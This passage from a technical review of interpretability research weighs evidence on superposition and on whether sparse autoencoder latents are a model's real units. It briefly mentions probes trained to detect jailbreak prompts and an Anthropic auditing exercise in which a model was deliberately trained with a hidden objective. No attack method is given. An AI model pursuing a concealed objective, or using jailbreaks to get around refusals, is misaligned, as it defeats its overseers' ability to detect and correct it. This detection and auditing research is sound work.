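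The networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues had seen ordinary networks switch abruptly between ways of storing a feature, but in smaller experiments with two or three features, the networks with experts switched gradually. Superposition still helped, because the ordinary network rebuilt its inputs more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

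If this carries over to language models, the MLP layers of mixture-of-experts models may contain less superposition than the original toy models suggest. There is no reason to expect the same of the residual stream, because all of a language model's experts share one stream and the toy networks had nothing equivalent.

### Reading concepts from signs

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with superposition. Their method, Bag of Dims, reads each coordinate of the residual stream separately and keeps only its sign. To find a concept such as animals, they take 50 example tokens and look for coordinates whose sign separates these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A token's score for the concept is the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

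They tested up to 175 concepts in four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A token belonging to a concept outscored a random other token more than 99% of the time, and 82–96% of the time on running text. Even the single best coordinate for a concept separated its tokens well, averaging a score of 0.85–0.88. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate scored below about 0.65 in 95% of cases.

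So individual coordinates carry readable information, which fits the evidence that training with Adam makes the stream's axes special. But a coordinate can still belong to many concepts. Nalagatla and colleagues' automatic search found 81,006 concepts in one layer of Mistral 7B, with a median of 92 coordinates each. The stream has 4,096 coordinates, so if that median is typical, the average coordinate belongs to about 1,800 concepts. Their interventions also suggest that concepts are spread across many coordinates. Flipping the signs for a concept made the model less likely to produce related tokens only when they flipped more than about 200–500 coordinates.

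Finding 81,006 concepts in 4,096 dimensions doesn't prove superposition either. Ten independent yes-or-no coordinates have 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination could be named as a concept even if there were only ten independent features. The automatic search groups tokens with similar signs, but doesn't test whether the concepts vary independently or whether the model uses each of them.

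### What would count against superposition?

The clearest evidence against superposition would be a set of perpendicular directions, at most one per dimension of a layer, that explained the layer's activations and their effects as well as a much larger dictionary does. The features would then fit in the layer without overlapping, though they might not line up with individual neurons. It would also count against superposition if researchers tested more and more independent concepts and the number a decoder could recover levelled off at or below the number of dimensions.

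Another approach is to look for interference. In the toy model's pentagon, two active features can produce a false reading of a third that lies between them. If language models use superposition, researchers who know the directions of three such features should be able to predict similar mistakes on new text. Failing to find such mistakes would be only weak evidence against superposition, because later layers may remove the interference. Hänni and colleagues' hand-built networks include layers for this purpose.

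If a model corrects errors in this way, a small disturbance along a feature's direction should mostly fade in later layers, while a larger one, which is harder to distinguish from the real feature, should persist. To show that the correction is specific to features, researchers would have to compare these disturbances with equally large ones in random directions. If the model responded to both in the same way, the test would provide no evidence that it was removing interference between features.

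Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that superposition conflicts with universality, the claim that different models learn the same features. Research on scaling suggests that two models with the same number of parameters will perform about equally well even if one is twice as wide and has a quarter as many layers. If they learn the same features, the wider model must fit four times as many into each layer, and therefore twice as many per dimension. But according to Katta, the number of features that fit in a dimension depends on how rarely they occur, which is the same for both models because they train on the same data. Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory or the models learn different features.

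This argument holds only if both models represent as many features as they can. If the deep model has spare capacity, the wide one can pack the same features more tightly. Katta also divides the features evenly among the layers, although the residual stream can carry one feature through many layers. The argument would be stronger if researchers could measure how close real models are to their limit, but that again requires a way to count features.

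## Do sparse autoencoders find more than random baselines do?

To list the features in a layer, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder. Training produces a list whatever the data are, so the list alone isn't evidence that its entries are the model's own features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list:

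*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x*′ = *Dz* + *c*

Each entry of *z* is called a latent. A latent's row in the matrix *E* determines which inputs activate it, and its column in *D* is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder also have biases, *b* and *c*. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most latents at zero. The columns of *D* have length 1 because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking *z* and lengthening the columns.

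For example, suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild the vector with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2, so the penalty is lower when only the third is used.

Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

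This process doesn't label the latents, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent. If it is right about 90 texts out of 100, the latent's interpretability score is 0.90. The score measures how well the description predicts the latent's activations, but not whether the model being studied uses the latent's direction in *D*.

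### Comparisons with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained their main autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

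The researchers chose this latent because it was easy to analyse, so they also rated a wider sample. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn looked at examples from the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

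In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to guess which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is better evidence than a score based on activations alone, because the autoencoder's training did not use the effects on the model's output.

Templeton and colleagues showed that some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet also affect behaviour. One latent responds to errors in code. It activated for a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not for typos in English prose. When the researchers held it at three times its usual maximum, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they held it at a large negative value, Claude read code with a bug and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. Another latent responds to functions that add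 numbers. When the researchers forced it on while Claude read code that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3. When they held the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

The researchers inferred what these latents meant from texts that activated them, then intervened on the latents in texts that didn't. The results could easily have failed to match the descriptions, so they are good evidence about these latents. But the researchers hand-picked these latents from millions. For random samples of latents, the main comparison in both papers was with neurons, which are easy to beat because so many of them are polysemantic.

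### Transformers with random weights

A harder test is to train autoencoders on a transformer with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings. They also used the models' weights from before training. For each autoencoder, they labelled 100 latents and scored the labels with Llama 3.1 70B.

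In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the labels for a random transformer describe something real in the text rather than anything the model learned.

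A random transformer can pass this information on because multiplying by a random matrix preserves sparse structure. If *x* = *Fz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and the columns of *F* are their directions, then multiplying by a matrix *M* gives *MFz*, which changes the features' directions but not *z*. An autoencoder can therefore still find a latent for the word "file", and descriptions like "activates on the word 'file'" are the easiest to score well on. Heap and colleagues also found that random MLP layers can make unstructured inputs look sparser. They didn't determine whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more.

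Other measures did distinguish trained models from random ones. The researchers calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each token's share of the activity. Entropy is higher when the activity is spread more widely: a latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. But entropy was also high in the control with random embeddings, where the latents were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy is a good sign only if the latent is also interpretable.

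The interpretability scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small. This fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't interpret most of the others. According to Heap and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and others also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

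Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* defended autoencoders on similar grounds. One argued that the scores were close because single-token latents are easy to label, and noted that all three examples from random models in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Three examples are weak evidence, but the entropy results support the same explanation. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say their results don't show that autoencoders fail on trained models.

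### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They assigned 3,200 artificial features random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated vectors with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent.

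The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average vector. When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that learns nested dictionaries of different sizes) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

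In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all feature activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

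The explanation is different for the version with equal frequencies. An autoencoder has 3,200 directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, so it can find 20 that add up to roughly the right vector even if none of them is a feature.

However, this test fits unusually many features into 100 dimensions. By Vompa's formula for typical inputs, it takes about 2,100 dimensions to guarantee accurate linear readings of 20 active features out of 3,200. TopK succeeded when the features occurred equally often, so it was still possible to find the directions, but the other designs might do better with more dimensions.

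Results on a different artificial dataset were better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each on data with 16,384 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Chanin matched each latent to a different true feature, and the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs was 0.56–0.79 for nearly all the autoencoders. On data from the same benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues got averages of 0.64–0.83 for TopK autoencoders and 0.31–0.50 for the other designs. The two studies used different settings and slightly different measures, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but recovery clearly depends a lot on the data and the autoencoder's design.

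### Autoencoders with frozen parts

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues needed a different baseline. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting one part to random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random, so each latent responds to a random pattern. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
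- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on interpretability and on two other tests. In the probing test, they picked the single latent that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and used it alone as a classifier. In the editing test, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

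On Gemma-2-2B, the best frozen designs scored slightly lower than fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and probing (0.69 versus 0.72), and slightly higher on editing (0.73 versus 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues concluded that scoring well on these measures doesn't prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

For each measure, these figures come from the frozen design that scored best. The table shows the full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where no single frozen design matched full training on every measure.

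| Design | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

#### How random is the soft-frozen design?

The soft-frozen design did best on reconstruction and editing, but its directions are far from fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, which training can choose. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a given feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the best of the autoencoder's 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 with any given feature.

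Korznikov and colleagues chose this design because they noticed that most of the improvement in normal training happens before the directions move far. Explained variance was already 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. They calculated that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the 0.8 limit of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so soft-frozen latents can't point almost exactly at such a feature, but they can still point partly towards it. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a learned part of 0.31, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Explained variance fell more, from 0.79 to 0.69.

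The baseline's design matters most for the interpretability result, because the score depends only on when a latent activates, and a soft-frozen autoencoder learns that freely. A soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder's score of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that random activation patterns are as interpretable as learned ones. The frozen encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is surprisingly many for random patterns, but far short of full training, where the average score was 0.90.

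#### Close scores aren't always a tie

Fully trained autoencoders were usually better on the other measures too. Across both language models, they beat the frozen designs by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each design had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons may have had too little data to detect a difference.

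An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on the editing test, because it fails to change the intended fact but preserves all the others. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only about 0.05 better than no edit, while the trained autoencoder's 0.72 is about 0.22 better. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527. The similar scores at that layer mostly mean that neither autoencoder could edit the model.

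### Are the features or the measures at fault?

If an autoencoder with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, either the trained one hasn't found real features or the measures can't show whether it has. Chanin's audit of a standard set of benchmarks at least partly supports the second explanation.

Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the scores vary by chance. Two single runs need to differ by at least 0.035 on single-latent probing, or 0.016 on interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap in probing for Gemma-2-2B could therefore be run-to-run noise, while the 0.03 gap in interpretability probably isn't. These thresholds come from a different autoencoder, so they are only a rough guide.

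On the artificial data with known features, autoencoders that recovered the features better tended to score higher on probing (rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87), so probing does measure something relevant. But in the easiest version of the test, with 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained autoencoder was more than 99% accurate, though their feature quality varied widely. A benchmark like this can identify a bad autoencoder without showing which of two decent ones is better.

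Two other benchmarks in the set did much worse. One removes latents to correct a biased classifier, and a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on it. On the other, scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer. Korznikov and colleagues didn't use either benchmark, so these failures don't explain their results. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and editing benchmarks in this way because the artificial data contain no text to describe and no language model to edit.

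Learned latents clearly outperformed random ones on a more demanding task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match items such as formal mathematical statements, giving more weight to rare latents. As a control, it replaced the encoder with a random one with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The trained autoencoder did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10–0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.25 if it always comes fourth.

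Overall, the evidence suggests that autoencoders find some real structure and that the usual scores measure it poorly. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". But even with better benchmarks, the original claim may not fully hold. In the artificial data with unequal frequencies, most autoencoders missed more than 90% of the features, and researchers could not have noticed this from the reconstructions alone.

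The steering results in Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to dismiss than an average score, because each latent had a specific effect that matched its description. They would be more convincing with a comparison to a frozen-decoder autoencoder. If that autoencoder also had a latent that made Claude invent errors in correct code, steering wouldn't be good evidence that the original autoencoder had learned the right direction.

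## Are sparse autoencoder features stable and useful enough to be the model's own units?

Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched their descriptions. If latents in general are the model's own units, autoencoders trained on the same activations should also learn the same latents, whatever random weights they start from, and tools built on latents should do at least as well as tools that don't use them. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that latents are the model's units, because two autoencoders can learn the same pattern in the text even if the model never uses it. But if two autoencoders of the same size learn different latents, at most one of them can have found the full set of the model's units.

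### Do two training runs find the same latents?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

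Only 42% of the 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M were shared. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Chance doesn't explain these matches, because the best of 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would typically reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of one dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as definite articles in legal language, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Agreement between runs rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. It was higher for older designs that penalise activity than for TopK, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 found that runs shared more than 90% of their latents. The instability therefore depends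 partly on the design, but large models seem to need large dictionaries, which are the least consistent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream to see which latents reappear across runs. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

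Most latents reappeared either almost always (stable) or almost never (unstable). Deleting a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were also active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%) and tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

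Two runs can learn different latents that cover the same space, so an unmatched latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, but no cosine between them is above 0.67, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens. They trained a classifier to recognise one run's unstable latents from their directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. The unstable latents therefore seem to occupy roughly the same region in each run, with the autoencoder dividing it differently each time. However, the region's effective size is about 60% of the stream's dimensions, and any two regions that large overlap a lot.

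Multi-dimensional features such as the weekday circle could produce this pattern, because nothing determines where around the circle the latents point. In that case, the region would be a better candidate for the model's unit than any single latent in it.

### What happens as dictionaries grow?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). The differences between runs already count against uniqueness. To test the other two properties, they compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

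The first test added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the enlarged dictionary was usually representing the same thing twice. A dictionary of 1,536 latents contained 657 with no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. A small dictionary is expected to be incomplete, but the reconstruction error kept falling up to the largest dictionary, so there was no sign of a size at which a dictionary would be complete.

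Larger dictionaries also split and combine the latents of smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen latents split, as when one for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) became three more specific ones. Splitting is compatible with autoencoders finding real units, because a larger dictionary might simply show more detail. Combining is harder to reconcile with that idea. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but each input needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, one for each combination, each input needs only one. Since training rewards having few active latents, a larger dictionary will tend to learn "blue square", even if the network itself has only the six simpler features.

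Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This second autoencoder broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

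This is good evidence that latents share meaningful structure, but weaker evidence that the model has no Einstein feature. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Related concepts can also have overlapping directions even when none is built from the others, as "Christmas" and "December" did in the toy networks trained on Wikipedia.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in latents with apparently simple meanings. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent seems to respond to words that start with S, and it is active on most of them but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a component for "starts with S". The researchers call this absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

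This happens because the sparsity penalty is higher when separate latents represent the word "short" and its first letter than when a single latent points along the sum of the two directions. The autoencoder therefore learns the merged direction and keeps the "starts with S" latent off whenever the word is "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the specific feature absorbed the general one, and they proved that this absorption lowers the training loss. The autoencoder got two of the features wrong even though the data was built from true features that were linear and sparse.

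They also checked that the absorbed information matters in Gemma. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by other researchers, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. No autoencoder had first-letter latents that matched a linear probe.

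Absorption is hard to notice when researchers interpret a latent in the usual way, by looking at texts that activate it. For a "starts with S" latent, they will see only words that start with S. They can find the words starting with S that fail to activate it only if they already have a list of words that should activate it.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Even an imperfect dictionary might be useful, and the fairest test is to compare it with methods that don't need one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from Gemma-2-9B's activations. They simulated a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then let the practitioner also try probes that used 16 or 128 autoencoder latents.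 The practitioner picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Latent probes also failed to help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

A latent's description can be misleading. For example, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) On French translations it scored 0.64, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase. The latent may still correspond to something real in the model, but not to the concept of a living room.

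According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, latents repeatedly looked better than the baselines during the project until the researchers improved the baselines. In one case, the researchers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of only its activation at the last token, and latent probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% after they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too.

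#### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the descriptions of the autoencoders' own latents, so each should have had a matching latent. For steering, a language model rated how well each response included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over the four layers.

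| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces compute by training only a small number of added weights. Taking the difference in average activations is the method used earlier to find the refusal direction.

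Much of the gap in detection comes from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model, so the task was easy. Choosing the latent with labelled examples didn't improve steering. Linear probes detected concepts very well but steered even worse than latents, so a direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for producing it.

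Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that autoencoders steer better than AxBench reported. They matched latents to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only latents that scored well on a measure of influence on the model's output, then took the 50 best matches. These latents steered nearly as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions.

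This shows that some latents steer much better than the average in AxBench. However, Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents that worked best and tested the concepts those latents matched. Someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept, and the result doesn't show that the dictionary will contain a good latent for it.

#### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, a task closer to real safety work. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested the probes on others. They expected latents to do well because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

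Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders.

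These comparisons count more against the usefulness of latents than against the claim that they are the model's units. A linear probe can combine hundreds of units into one direction, so it could outperform even a perfect dictionary. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly note that even the true features might give only a small advantage in probing. But these points don't explain the information lost in reconstruction, which a complete dictionary would have kept.

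### Can autoencoders discover unknown concepts?

Linear probes and AxBench's other supervised methods require someone to specify the concept in advance, a limitation Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without that specification, so its defenders argue that it should be judged as a tool for discovery.

There is some evidence that sparse autoencoder latents can expose problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human text from ChatGPT's fairly well, but it mostly responded to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Another latent led them to suspect errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and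 ungrammatical sentences. The combined vote of three language models differed from the label on 25% of the 1,000 sentences tested.

But the researchers could have made both discoveries without an autoencoder. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was most active on punctuation. The same kind of probe also exposed the mislabelled sentences. Latents still have some advantages, because many already have published descriptions and they can separate patterns that a single probe would mix together. The grammar latent was also considerably more accurate than the logistic regression probe on the mislabelled sentences, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

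The same question arises when laboratories use autoencoders to audit models. In an auditing exercise at Anthropic, teams searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Autoencoders helped, but semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was also a good baseline. Auditors can check what they find by other means, so a finding can be valuable whether or not the latent is one of the model's units. Failing to find a worrying latent is much less informative, since an autoencoder from another training run might have contained one.

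Latents for rare concepts are less reliable, and those concepts are probably where discovery would be most valuable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in GPT-2 stay active when a text is paraphrased. Common latents almost always did, but rare ones stayed active 65% of the time in a dictionary of 3,072 latents and 58.5% in one of 12,288, which also allowed more latents to be active at once. Some of these failures are correct behavior, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase drops that word. But the failures were concentrated among latents that had only just made it into the set of most active ones, and which a small change can push out.

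Gerasimov and colleagues' work suggests a partial remedy. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as a normal one. This makes the dictionary more reproducible, but a reproducible latent can still have exceptions like "short".

### Do newer designs fix these problems?

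Matryoshka autoencoders are the most direct attempt to prevent absorption. Each of the smaller dictionaries nested inside them must reconstruct the activations alone. If "starts with S" is in the small dictionary and "short" is only in the larger one, the small dictionary can't use the "short" latent, so training favors keeping "starts with S" active on that word. Smith and colleagues wrote that this design seemed to have made substantial progress in reducing both absorption and latents that combine several concepts.

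Progress on absorption hasn't clearly made latents more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka, and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that wasn't statistically significant. The benchmarks may be too noisy to show small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats. Chanin's study didn't cover the measure of absorption, so its results don't undermine the reported progress on absorption.

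Fixing one problem can make another worse. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption when more latents could be active at once. But when Huang and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128, the reliability of rare latents under paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents also reduces agreement between runs. These studies used different models and designs, so the trade-off may be avoidable. Huang and colleagues recovered 8.8 percentage points of reliability by training the autoencoder so that the latents active on a text still rank above their closest competitors on its paraphrases.

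### Which sense of "monosemantic" survives?

Bricken and colleagues' claim holds up best if "monosemantic" means that people can usually tell what a latent responds to. Even then, a latent's description may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Because of absorption, an active latent is also stronger evidence that a concept is present than an inactive latent is that the concept is absent.

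If a model's own units must also reappear in another training run, many latents qualify, but dictionaries as a whole do not. In GPT-2, the stable latents account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, so researchers have good reason to check that a latent is stable before basing an explanation on it.

Little evidence supports the strongest meaning, that latents are the units in which the model computes. The latents an autoencoder learns depend on its dictionary size, sparsity setting and random seed, none of which are properties of the model. The model could still have such units, since in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data the units existed and the autoencoder merged them. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

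## Do circuits hold up under other methods and in other models?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. Researchers can build circuits from autoencoder latents, but the most studied circuit in a language model consists of attention heads, so the problems with latents don't affect it. Its own problem is that it seems to work better under some testing methods than others.

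### The indirect object circuit

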